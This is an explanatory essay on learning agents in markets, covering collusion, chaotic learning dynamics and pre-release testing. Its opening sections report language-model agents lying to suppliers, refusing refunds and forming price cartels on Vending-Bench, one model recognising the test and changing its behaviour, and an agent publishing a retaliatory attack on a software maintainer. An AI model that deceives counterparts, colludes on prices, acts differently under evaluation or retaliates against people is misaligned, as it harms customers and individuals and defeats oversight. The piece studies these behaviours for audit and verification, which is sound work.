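In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared newer models. The balances below are averages from games each model played alone, but the conduct described also includes behavior the company saw in the Arena.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
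| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. A learning agent that recorded this outcome would have had good reason to repeat the lie.

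The model with the highest balance never lied, so misconduct wasn't necessary for success. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deception by Opus 4.8, but the model earned much less than its predecessor. It also sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, so its low earnings reflect gullibility as well as honesty.

These agents showed little that was clearly learning from their counterparts. Their weights stayed fixed, and each game started from scratch. They could learn within a game by keeping notes, and Grok 4.7 noted a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. But Opus 5.5 told the lie about sodas on the sixth day, before it had much chance to learn whether lying worked. The lie was most likely a habit from its original training, triggered by a refusal. Researchers would have to compare early and late months, or games with and without notes,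 to find out whether success makes lies more common.

The differences between versions also suggest that the behaviour comes from the original training. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel. Opus 4.8 largely avoided such behaviour. Later, in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate collusion in the Arena. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

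Some models may behave differently because they recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper that introduced the simulation. The model suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of an exam, placed only small orders, and finished twelfth.

Financial trouble can also change an agent's conduct. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated economy of small businesses in which many of the agents' companies went bankrupt. Pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose and how often, and the options that seemed likely to help were often harmful, such as dealings on the dark web. This too is a reaction to circumstances, but it could become a learned habit if the agent kept a record of what had rescued the business.

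### An agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the submission because the project reserved that task for people. The agent then researched his background and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as Shambaugh described in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

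The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets agents edit the file containing their standing instructions. The agent's operator later released the file anonymously. It included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down. The operator denied ordering the attack and couldn't say how some of those lines had got there. If the agent added them, its earlier experience may have made it more combative, but if the operator wrote them, an agent that had learned nothing could have carried out the same attack.

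Nothing suggests that this agent had benefited from an earlier attack, and the post didn't get its code accepted. The case shows that an agent can retaliate against a real person, but not that it learned to do so from rewards. Pricing programs are a clearer example of learned retaliation.

### How sellers learn to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simulated sellers set prices using Q-learning. This learning rule keeps a table with one estimate for each combination of situation and action. The estimate is the total profit the seller expects if it takes that action now and the best available ones afterwards. After each round, the seller updates one entry:

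new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the estimate changes, and δ, which is below 1, makes later profits count for less. The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time.

In the main experiment, two sellers each chose among 15 prices based on the pair of prices from the previous round. There were 225 possible pairs, so each seller's table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The sellers couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. On average, their profits ended up about 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

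A smaller invented game with two prices shows how this can happen. Each cell gives a seller's own profit.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 0 |
| Seller charges low | 4 | 1 |

A low price earns more in any single round, whatever the rival does. Two sellers that remember the last round's prices can still learn to keep prices high:

1. Both start with random prices. The low price earns more in each round, so both sellers' estimates come to favour it and prices fall.
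2. The sellers still experiment, and occasionally both charge the high price in the same round. Each earns 3 instead of 1, so the estimate for the high price rises in the situation where this happened. If they repeat it often enough, they begin to charge high prices regularly.
3. One seller tries a price cut. It earns 4 and its rival earns 0. The two sellers are now in a new situation, with one high and one low price in the last round. If each expects the other to charge low there, charging low earns 1 and charging high earns 0, so both learn to charge low.
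4. After that round of low prices, both return to the high price, because their estimates show that it leads to 3 a round.

Suppose δ is 0.9. Keeping the price high earns 3 every round forever, which is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A price cut earns 4, then 1, then 3 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2. Suppose also that a seller overestimates the value of a cut at 31, and α is 0.15. After one attempt, its estimate falls to 0.85 × 31 + 0.15 × 29.2 = 30.73. After five, it drops just below 30, and from then on the seller cuts its price only when it experiments.

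The round of low prices works as a punishment, although each seller charges the low price only because that price has the highest estimate. The sellers may instead stay at the low price without reaching this pattern, since neither gains by raising its price alone.

To test directly for punishment, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back towards their earlier level. Hartline notes that reading such sellers' source code would reveal no intent to collude, because nobody programmed the punishment.

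### Slow learning and high prices without threats

These sellers learned to collude slowly. In the main experiment, prices settled after an average of about 850,000 rounds, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour and about 19 months for one that changed them every minute. Sellers could do most of the learning in a simulation before release, but the punishment would then depend on how closely real rivals resembled the simulated ones.

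The result also depends on the number of sellers. With three sellers, profits reached only 64 percent of the way to the monopoly level, and with four they reached 56 percent.

High prices can also arise without any punishment. Hartline describes work by Banchio and Skrzypacz on Q-learning sellers that don't remember past prices. Such a seller can't base its price on whether a rival has just cut its own, because its table has no entry for that situation. It can still overprice because it makes the statistical mistake of using its past profits from each price to predict future profits, even though those past profits depended on what its rival was charging at the time.

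In the two-price game, suppose both sellers charge the low price for a long time and earn 1 each. By chance, both then switch to the high price and earn 3. Each seller still has the low price recorded as earning 1, although cutting its price now would earn it 4. A seller that updates only the entry for the price it charged won't discover the higher payoff until it tries the low price again. If it rarely experiments, prices can stay high for a long time.

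A seller that could see what every price would have earned wouldn't make this mistake. Asker and colleagues found competitive prices when sellers had this information and higher prices when each saw only the result of its own price. Overpricing that comes from this mistake is less stable than overpricing backed by punishment, because a rival with better software would gain by undercutting, whereas punishment makes the same cut unprofitable.

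### Petrol stations and language-model sellers

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software was widely available from 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no record of which stations bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Stations that adopted it may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so they used adoption across each station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

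Margins rose at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors, but not at adopters without competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations understand their customers, adopters with no competitors, or whose competitor had not adopted it, should have benefited too.

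The study had no direct observations of the programs, so the higher margins could have come from learned punishment, from the statistical mistake described above, or from fixed rules that matched a rival's price. The evidence shows that pricing software can raise real prices, but not that the programs learned to do so after release.

Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning sellers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents built on such models quickly set prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Small changes in prompt wording greatly affected the prices. The agents carried lessons forward by writing down plans and reading them in later rounds, but they also had knowledge of price wars from their original training.

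Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, show how much a prompt can change agents' behavior. In one of their games, two agents bid for network capacity and receive shares in proportion to their bids. If the full capacity is worth 2 to each agent, the Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5, which gives each half the capacity and a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each, but their profits rise to 0.9 and the network owner's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2.

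Agents told to maximize their profit in the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium. They settled on low bids when another prompt explained the benefit of bidding low together and told them to signal their intention and punish a rival that exploited them. The researchers had therefore supplied the strategy that Q-learning sellers have to discover. When several agents could see only the total of the others' bids, they no longer came close to the most profitable outcome, because they couldn't tell who had bid what.

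### Auditing sellers by their regret

Under current legal theory, collusion generally means an explicit agreement, so sellers that learn to keep prices high without one may not be breaking the law. Hartline and his co-authors propose that regulators instead check whether each seller behaves competitively, which they define as having vanishing swap regret.

The two high-priced sellers in the earlier game would fail this test. Each earns 3 a round but would have earned 4 by charging the low price while its rival charged the high one, so its regret is 1 a round. In reality, the rival would have punished the cut. Regret leaves out such reactions, which suits a regulator that wants to detect sellers that keep prices high for fear of retaliation.

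The regulator needs the seller's prices and sales, but not its source code. The prices must vary enough for the regulator to estimate what other prices would have earned. Since the regulator may not know the seller's costs, it calculates the regret for each possible cost and uses the lowest result. A seller may use private information, such as a demand forecast, and can pass the test no matter what its rivals do. Ordinary regret would be a weaker standard, because a seller could meet it and still be led by a rival into prices that are worse for customers.

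Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion. A seller also fails if it charges too much out of ignorance or openly commits to a high price in the hope that others will follow. Hartline treats this as acceptable because any seller can choose a learning rule that passes.

The amount of data could be a larger obstacle. One version of the test almost certainly passes sellers whose regret is below a chosen limit and fails those with more than twice that regret. The number of rounds that guarantees this grows in proportion to

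(k × P / (q × r))² × ln(k/d)

where k is the number of possible prices, P the highest price, q the smallest chance with which the seller tries any price, r the regret limit and d the test's chance of error. With ten prices, a 5 percent minimum chance of trying each, a limit of a tenth of the highest price and a 5 percent chance of error, the expression comes to about 21 million, before a constant that the theorem leaves open. This is a worst-case guarantee, so an audit may need far less data, and later work relaxes some of its assumptions. Halving the regret limit still quadruples the requirement.

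Sellers can also pass the audit when they shouldn't. High prices from sellers with low costs can look like competitive prices from sellers with high costs, and an auditor that doesn't know the true costs will pass them. Hartline and his co-authors found such cases when they simulated Q-learning sellers. A regulator with reliable information about costs could rule out many of these cases.

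## How predictable is behaviour when both sides are learning?

If an agent's counterpart doesn't learn, the same offer keeps bringing the same response, so the agent's estimates improve with practice. If the counterpart is learning too, each side's progress makes the other's experience out of date. Suppose the purchasing agent finds that a supplier's new sales agent gives way to low opening offers, and starts opening lower. The sales agent now sees low offers every week and learns to pad its list price, so what the purchasing agent learned is no longer correct, because it acted on it.

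### Two learners playing matching pennies

In matching pennies, the matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if both choose heads or both choose tails, and loses 1 otherwise. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time, and neither gains on average.

Suppose both players use multiplicative weights, the rule that favours actions with better records, with a step size of 0.5. Let x be the matcher's chance of choosing heads and y the mismatcher's. To keep luck out of the example, both learn from average payoffs, so the matcher credits heads with 2y − 1 and tails with 1 − 2y. The arithmetic is simplest with the log-odds of heads, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of heads divided by the chance of tails. After each round:

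- the matcher's log-odds rise by 2y − 1
- the mismatcher's log-odds fall by 2x − 1

Suppose the matcher starts at 60 percent heads and the mismatcher at 50 percent. The matcher has no reason to change after the first round, because both its choices earn the same. The mismatcher's log-odds of heads fall by 0.2, which lowers its chance of heads to 45 percent. The matcher then moves towards tails, and the mismatcher later has to reverse direction.

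The table compares this run with one in which the matcher starts at 61 percent. All figures are chances of heads, in percent.

| Round | Run A: matcher | Run A: mismatcher | Run B: matcher | Run B: mismatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 61.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 52.7 | 36.5 | 53.0 | 35.3 |
| 8 | 29.7 | 51.0 | 28.0 | 50.8 |
| 12 | 57.3 | 77.8 | 56.9 | 79.9 |
| 16 | 85.3 | 36.2 | 87.3 | 37.6 |
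| 20 | 34.4 | 8.2 | 38.6 | 6.7 |
| 24 | 3.9 | 55.8 | 3.4 | 46.7 |
| 28 | 28.8 | 97.5 | 18.6 | 97.0 |

Play spirals outward around the equilibrium. In run A, the matcher's chance of choosing heads falls from 60 to 30 percent, climbs to 85 and then drops to 4. The chances in the two runs stay within about two percentage points of each other for the first 16 rounds. They are ten points apart by round 28, and in round 29 the matcher has a 51 percent chance of choosing heads in run A and a 37 percent chance in run B.

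### How fast small differences grow

A little algebra explains the outward spiral. Let u and v be the two players' log-odds and η the step size. Near the equilibrium, 2x − 1 is about u/2 and 2y − 1 is about v/2, so each round changes u to u + ηv and v to v − ηu. Squaring and adding gives

new (u² + v²) = (1 + η²) × old (u² + v²)

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per round. The gap between two runs obeys the same equations, so it grows at the same rate and doubles every 2 ln 2 / ln(1 + η²) rounds, or about every 1.39/η² rounds when the step size η is small. The doubling time is about 6 rounds for a step size of 0.5, 139 for 0.1, and 13,900 for 0.01. In the two runs above, the gap in log-odds grew 14-fold over 27 rounds, doubling about every seven. Growth slows as the players become nearly certain of their choices.

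In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved a general version for two-player zero-sum games, except trivial ones in which each side has an action that is always best. They considered a small region of starting points, each a slightly different record of past payoffs, and showed that its volume grows exponentially. Some points must therefore move apart exponentially fast, and a tiny difference doubles in time at most of the order of 1/η². This sensitivity to starting conditions is called Lyapunov chaos, or the butterfly effect. The result also covers players with different step sizes, step sizes that shrink slowly, a wider family of learning rules, and networks of many agents.

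Chaos limits how far ahead an observer can forecast play, because errors in measuring the players' records keep doubling. Measuring both records a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast only by the time an error takes to double ten times, or about 60 rounds at a step size of 0.5.

The theorem applies only to the players' cumulative payoffs, and only while every action keeps at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that players learn from average payoffs, whereas real agents see individual results, so luck would make their play hard to forecast even without chaos. The proof also requires a small step size, at most 1/512 in a game with two actions per side. At 1/512, a difference near the equilibrium takes about 363,000 rounds to double. That would be almost 7,000 years for a purchasing agent that haggles once a week, but about four days for bidding software that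 enters an auction every second.

Chaos also makes an incident hard to reproduce. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) points out that a chaotic system magnifies the tiny rounding errors computers make at every step, and that these errors vary between machines. It cites a researcher's account of a training run whose error rate jumped from under 25 percent to 99.97 percent after another team changed a default rounding setting. That run involved a single system, but two competing learners could magnify rounding errors in a similar way.

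### Average play and losing streaks

An older theorem seems to contradict all this, because it implies that average play in a zero-sum game approaches an equilibrium if both players have vanishing regret. Suppose the matcher earns an average of w per round and each player's regret is at most r per round. Then the matcher can't earn more than w + r per round against the mismatcher's average mix, and the mismatcher can't hold the matcher's average mix below w − r. So if both played their average mixes, neither could gain more than 2r per round by switching, which makes the mixes an approximate equilibrium.

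Both results hold because a point circling a centre can have its average position at the centre without ever going near it. Cheung and Piliouras compare this to two competing political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing between extremes.

Averages give little comfort to a player with limited funds. In run A, the matcher's expected results come in streaks:

| Rounds | Matcher's total |
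|---|---|
| 2–4 | −0.06 |
| 5–7 | +0.13 |
| 8–11 | −0.27 |
| 12–15 | +0.53 |
| 16–19 | −0.94 |
| 20–23 | +1.55 |
| 24–28 | −2.29 |

Over all 28 rounds, the matcher loses an average of only 0.05 per round. But with $10,000 at stake in each round, the last streak costs it about $22,900. A firm that started with $12,000 would be about $1,600 in debt by round 28, and its next winning streak would come too late to prevent this.

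An operator who watches only rewards can also miss unusual behaviour. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated matches between Q-learning agents and players designed to have human-like attitudes to risk. When players of matching pennies could remember two rounds, some settled into choosing the same side of the coin nine times out of ten, yet the two players' rewards stayed almost even in nearly every pairing. The simulated humans follow a psychological model, so real people might behave differently.

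### Which games produce chaos

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer were the first to demonstrate chaotic learning in a basic two-player game, in *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game* (2002). They simulated two players who gradually adjusted how often they chose rock, paper and scissors. In the zero-sum version, play followed a simple path from some starting points and a chaotic one from others. With payoffs that made the game no longer zero-sum, play could be chaotic for a while before settling into a simpler pattern.

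Galla and Farmer tested whether such games are exceptions in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011). They generated two-player games with random payoffs and 50 possible moves for each player, then had both players learn with a version of multiplicative weights that can discount older rounds. Each round, a player reduces every move's score by a fraction α and adds what that move would have earned. When α is 0, all past rounds count equally, and when α is 1, only the last round counts.

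Players' strategies tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. When the two sides' payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, strategies tended to keep changing, in repeating cycles in some games and chaotically in others. The most complex behaviour appeared when payoffs were moderately opposed and memories were long, conditions that resemble much of commerce. These findings are compatible with chaos in matching pennies, even though it is a zero-sum game, because the players there never forget.

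In the chaotic games, payoffs changed little for long periods and then fluctuated in bursts, much as prices do in financial markets. In the most complex example, a player's probability of choosing a move could fall as low as 10⁻⁷², and the player could later use it often. A test run while the probability was that low would almost certainly not reveal the move.

How well chaotic play can be predicted also depends on how complex it is. If play follows a fairly simple pattern, a careful observer can predict what comes next from similar moments in the past. If it varies in too many ways at once, no realistic amount of data is enough. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable for this reason, whatever method the players use. For some learning systems, questions about long-run behaviour are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer them in every case.

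Real markets are not randomly generated games, so we can't use these simulations to estimate how often deployed agents will behave chaotically. Chaotic behaviour is probably more likely with more participants. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that, in random games, the range of settings in which learning converges shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

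### Crowds that overshoot

Chaos can also arise when agents have little reason to fight. In a congestion game, many drivers choose between two routes, and each route becomes slower as more people use it. Suppose all the drivers use navigation apps that learn by multiplicative weights. If a share x takes the first route today, the share tomorrow is

x / (x + (1 − x) × exp(a(x − b)))

where b is the share at equilibrium and a grows with both the number of drivers and the step size. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, simulate a case with b = 0.4, a = 35 and a starting share of 20 percent. The first route is then underused, so 99.6 percent of drivers take it the next day. The day after that, its share falls to about one driver in four million. Each app responds sensibly to yesterday's traffic, but they all respond at once.

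These swings lower average performance, unlike the chaos in zero-sum games. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that the players in Sato and colleagues' zero-sum game still achieve their best possible value over time. In the congestion game, drivers do worse on average than at equilibrium because they keep crowding onto one route and leaving the other empty.

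Chaos still occurs in large populations even when each agent adjusts its own step size, as Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) prove in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*. Their agents take smaller steps when one route has clearly been better, to avoid overshooting, and larger ones when the routes look alike. Infinitely many starting points lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again. The proof assumes that step sizes never shrink towards zero.

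### When learning settles down

Forgetting can reverse the outward spiral in matching pennies. If both players shrink their log-odds by a fraction α before each update, their distance from a nearby equilibrium changes by a factor of √((1 − α)² + η²) per round, where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.5, shrinking the log-odds by more than about 13.4 percent each round brings this factor below 1, so play spirals inward.

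The same remedy works less well for drivers. Bielawski and colleagues prove that when drivers react strongly, enough forgetting replaces chaos with a two-day cycle, so traffic becomes predictable but still doesn't settle. If 40 percent of drivers use the first route at equilibrium, drivers must forget more than a third of their record each day to produce this cycle. The more the routes differ in travel time, the more forgetting is needed.

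Forgetting has other drawbacks. It can move the point where learning settles away from the Nash equilibrium, and an agent that relies on only its last few rounds loses the guarantee of vanishing regret. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* shows that fading memory can itself lead to cycles and chaos.

A small change to the learning rule can also help. Optimistic multiplicative weights counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before it, which amounts to assuming that recent changes will continue. In matching pennies with a step size of 0.5, this rule shrinks the distance from equilibrium by about 29 percent a round once play is near it, while the ordinary rule increases it by 12 percent. Cheung and Tao explain that the optimistic rule converges in zero-sum games but is chaotic in coordination games, where both players receive the same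 payoff. The ordinary rule does the reverse. Most commerce combines both kinds of game, and a developer who doesn't know which kind an agent will face can't choose the stable rule in advance.

Some games are easy to predict whichever of these rules the players use. In the earlier game with the box supplier, cheap boxes always earn the supplier more, so two no-regret learners would settle on the Nash equilibrium of cheap boxes and small orders.

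### A convergence proof for language-model agents

Multiplicative weights responds to past outcomes without modelling the other side's goals. An agent that reasons about its counterpart might avoid the endless cycle of each side adjusting to the other. Kang (2026) proves in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that agents built on language models can reach an equilibrium this way without special training.

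Kang's agent keeps a list of rules that its counterpart might be following and updates the probability of each based on the counterpart's moves. It then picks one rule at random according to those probabilities and plays the best response to it. If every agent does this, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof avoids the moving-target problem by treating the counterpart's whole way of learning as one fixed rule, which maps every possible history to a next move and so can produce different moves each round.

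The assumptions exclude many of the situations in which learning is most dangerous:

- **The true rule must be on the list.** If a developer retrains the sales agent on dealings with other customers, its behaviour depends on events the purchasing agent never sees. A counterpart can also follow a plan that nobody thought to list.
- **The game can't be one like matching pennies.** Kang excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, so the proof doesn't conflict with the results on chaos in zero-sum games.
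- **Everyone must see every move.** A purchasing agent can't see what its supplier offers other buyers. One extension lets agents learn their own payoffs from private, noisy results, but the moves must still be public.
- **The agents may need a very long time.** The theorem promises convergence eventually and sets no deadline.

Kang also tested two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five non-zero-sum games. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and the scores come from rounds 190 to 200 of 20 runs. When any equilibrium counted as success, even a version that predicted only the next move scored 100 percent in every game.

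A harder test measured whether the agents could keep to one particular cooperative pattern. Kang's method succeeded in at least 99.5 percent of rounds, and the two simpler methods succeeded in none. But each agent's prompt described the pattern and included an instruction to expect the other agent to follow it, so the test didn't measure whether agents could find the pattern themselves. When the agents also had to learn their payoffs, success fell to between 73 and 79 percent. Separate software chose the moves by simulating how candidate strategies would perform, so the results don't show how a language model would act alone. No test used a different model or a hostile party as the counterpart.

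Even full convergence might not benefit anyone but the players. In the target pattern for one of the five games, two firms take turns offering promotions and punish any departure with a two-round price war, which resembles the tacit collusion that pricing agents learn.

Evidence from people also suggests that reasoning about an opponent does not always settle play. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) had groups play a many-player relative of rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of others. The groups fell into stable cycles. Players typically reasoned about two steps ahead and gained another half step with each session, so their reasoning kept the cycles going.

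### Feedback loops without learning

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how automated systems can drive each other to extremes. US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced much of the fall to a program selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts for a large investment fund. It was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Prices began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds.

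In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon offering *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fruit-fly genetics, for over a million dollars. About once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. Each cycle multiplied the price by about 1.268, so it doubled roughly every three days. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million in 52 days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93.

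Both failures mostly involved fixed rules rather than learning, so they are evidence that interacting programs can cause trouble quickly, but not that learning makes it worse. Learning might even have helped in the Amazon case, since a program that tracked its sales could have discovered that the textbook would not sell for a million dollars.

The book's price was also easy to predict for anyone who knew the two multipliers. If one seller had started 1 percent higher, the price would have stayed 1 percent higher throughout. In matching pennies, by contrast, the one-point difference between the two runs grew tenfold in 27 rounds, even though the players followed the same learning rules in both runs.

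## Can learned behaviour be verified before release?

Before releasing a learning agent, a developer can test its initial policy, the learning rule that will change that policy, or the agent as it learns while dealing with parties like those it will meet. In a policy test of the purchasing agent, the developer might send it thousands of supplier emails and check each reply. A learning-rule test would involve running the agent through many simulated years of dealings and examining its policy at the end of each year. A joint test would let simulated suppliers adapt to the agent while it adapts to them.

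A policy test measures how often the agent, as it is at release, fails. A learning-rule test shows how particular kinds of experience change the agent. A joint test can also reveal behaviour that requires two learners, such as Q-learning sellers learning to punish each other's price cuts.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose the developer tests the agent on 3,000 negotiations drawn at random from those it will face, and it never pays a fraudulent charge. If the agent's true failure rate were 0.1 percent and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3,000, or just under 5 percent. At higher failure rates, the chance would be smaller. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the agent fails in fewer than about one negotiation in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure put the rate below 3/n with the same confidence.

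An upper limit of 0.1 percent may still be too high. If the agent's users hold a million negotiations a year, that rate would mean 1,000 fraudulent payments a year. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

Independent trials are also hard to arrange. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 negotiations with each of 30 simulated suppliers, and whether the agent fails depends almost entirely on the supplier. The developer then has only 30 independent results, which show with the same confidence that fewer than about 9.5 percent of suppliers could defraud the agent.

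The trials provide no evidence about kinds of suppliers they did not include. If a new kind takes part in 5 percent of negotiations and defrauds the agent in a fifth of them, that alone produces a 1 percent failure rate, ten times the limit. A counterpart that searches for weaknesses can do more damage. In the ultimatum experiment described earlier, GPT-OSS-120B bargained evenly until the attacker found the right messages. More trials with an ordinary opponent would not have revealed this weakness.

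### What remains after an update

Learning replaces the policy that the developer tested. The new policy can fail where the old one did, or where it acts differently from the old one. Against the same counterparts,

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of negotiations that the update changes

Some learning rules limit how much one update can change an agent's behaviour. With multiplicative weights, a step size of 0.02 and payoffs between 0 and 1, one update can shift at most 0.5 percentage points of probability from some actions to others. If the agent makes one choice per negotiation, an upper limit of 0.1 percent on its failure rate rises to 0.6 percent after one update and 5.1 percent after ten. After 200 updates, the limit exceeds 100 percent and no longer rules out any failure rate.

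Retrained language models and agents with memory have no comparable limit. A single note in an agent's memory that head office has accepted a surcharge can change its answer to every later invoice. Any update therefore removes the guarantee, so the developer has to repeat the trials for each version. With a new version every five hours, as at Cursor, that would take more than 14,000 negotiations a day. About one in twenty versions with a failure rate of 0.1 percent would still pass.

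Testing the learning rule avoids some of this repetition, but each trial must then simulate a whole history of learning. An agent that negotiates weekly with each of four suppliers completes 208 negotiations a year, so 3,000 simulated years contain 624,000. Testing each of the 3,000 resulting policies in 3,000 further negotiations adds nine million. If no policy fails, the results would support the claim that a year of this kind of experience seldom produces a policy that fails, which would still hold as the agent updates. But the results cover only the kinds of history in the simulation. If the simulated suppliers never try to teach the agent a false lesson, the tests don't show whether real suppliers could steer it.

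### Why no general method predicts where learning leads

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) proved in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* that no method can calculate where learning will lead in every game, so a developer cannot always use calculation instead of sampling histories.

They studied replicator dynamics, a version of multiplicative weights in which time runs continuously. Both players have the same table of payoffs and start with the same probabilities, so one set of equations describes them both:

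rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (payoff of action i − average payoff)

Here xᵢ is the probability of action i, and both payoffs depend on the other player's current probabilities. An action that does better than average becomes more likely. The researchers asked whether the probabilities ever enter a given region, such as one where both players charge a high price more than half the time.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every computer program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. The argument has four steps:

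1. Cardona and colleagues, who were studying fluid flow, had written equations for a moving point that imitates a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory. The starting position encodes a program and its input. The point enters a certain region exactly when the program stops with a certain output.
2. The point moves on a sphere in 18-dimensional space. Andrade and colleagues extended the equations so that paths starting off the sphere approach it, then shifted the whole system so that all 18 coordinates stay positive.
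3. The same three researchers had proved earlier that the replicator dynamics of some game can reproduce any system of this form exactly. As the players' probabilities change, they carry out the computation.
4. A method that could always tell whether play enters a given region could therefore also tell whether any program stops. Since no procedure can do the latter, no such method exists.

Even with exact knowledge of the payoffs and the starting point, no general method can tell whether learning players will ever enter a given region of possible behaviour. A developer can follow the players and see if they enter it, but if they haven't after a very long time, they still might later. No general method can tell whether play approaches an equilibrium either. This limit is different from chaos, which makes forecasts fail because small measurement errors grow.

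The theorem shows only that such games exist. Many other games can still be analysed, including the simple game with the box supplier. The game in the proof may also have an enormous number of actions. Andrade and colleagues show that about 125 quadrillion are enough, though they consider this estimate loose.

Real software learns in separate steps rather than continuously. The researchers proved that the ordinary multiplicative weights rule, with small enough steps, can imitate any program whose outcome is clear within a fixed number of steps. They couldn't extend the proof to all programs, because the gap between stepwise and continuous learning can grow exponentially, and they left open whether the stepwise rule is undecidable too.

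A developer who knows both sides' learning rules can answer any question about the first 10,000 rounds by running them. Running them can answer questions about the distant future only in principle. Because a computer's memory is limited, a program without randomness must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. But two agents that store just three 64-bit totals between them have about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible states, so waiting for a repetition is impractical.

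A guarantee about an agent's payoffs can hold even when the path of play is undecidable. The continuous-time rule in the proof has bounded total regret in every game, so a developer who can't predict the agent's actions can still know that it will do almost as well as if it had always played its best single action.

### Partners that no learner can always work with

A developer usually doesn't know how the counterpart learns. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) asked whether a learner can manage without that knowledge if its partner is willing to cooperate.

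They begin with a small game. Each cell gives the learner's payoff.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner plays B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

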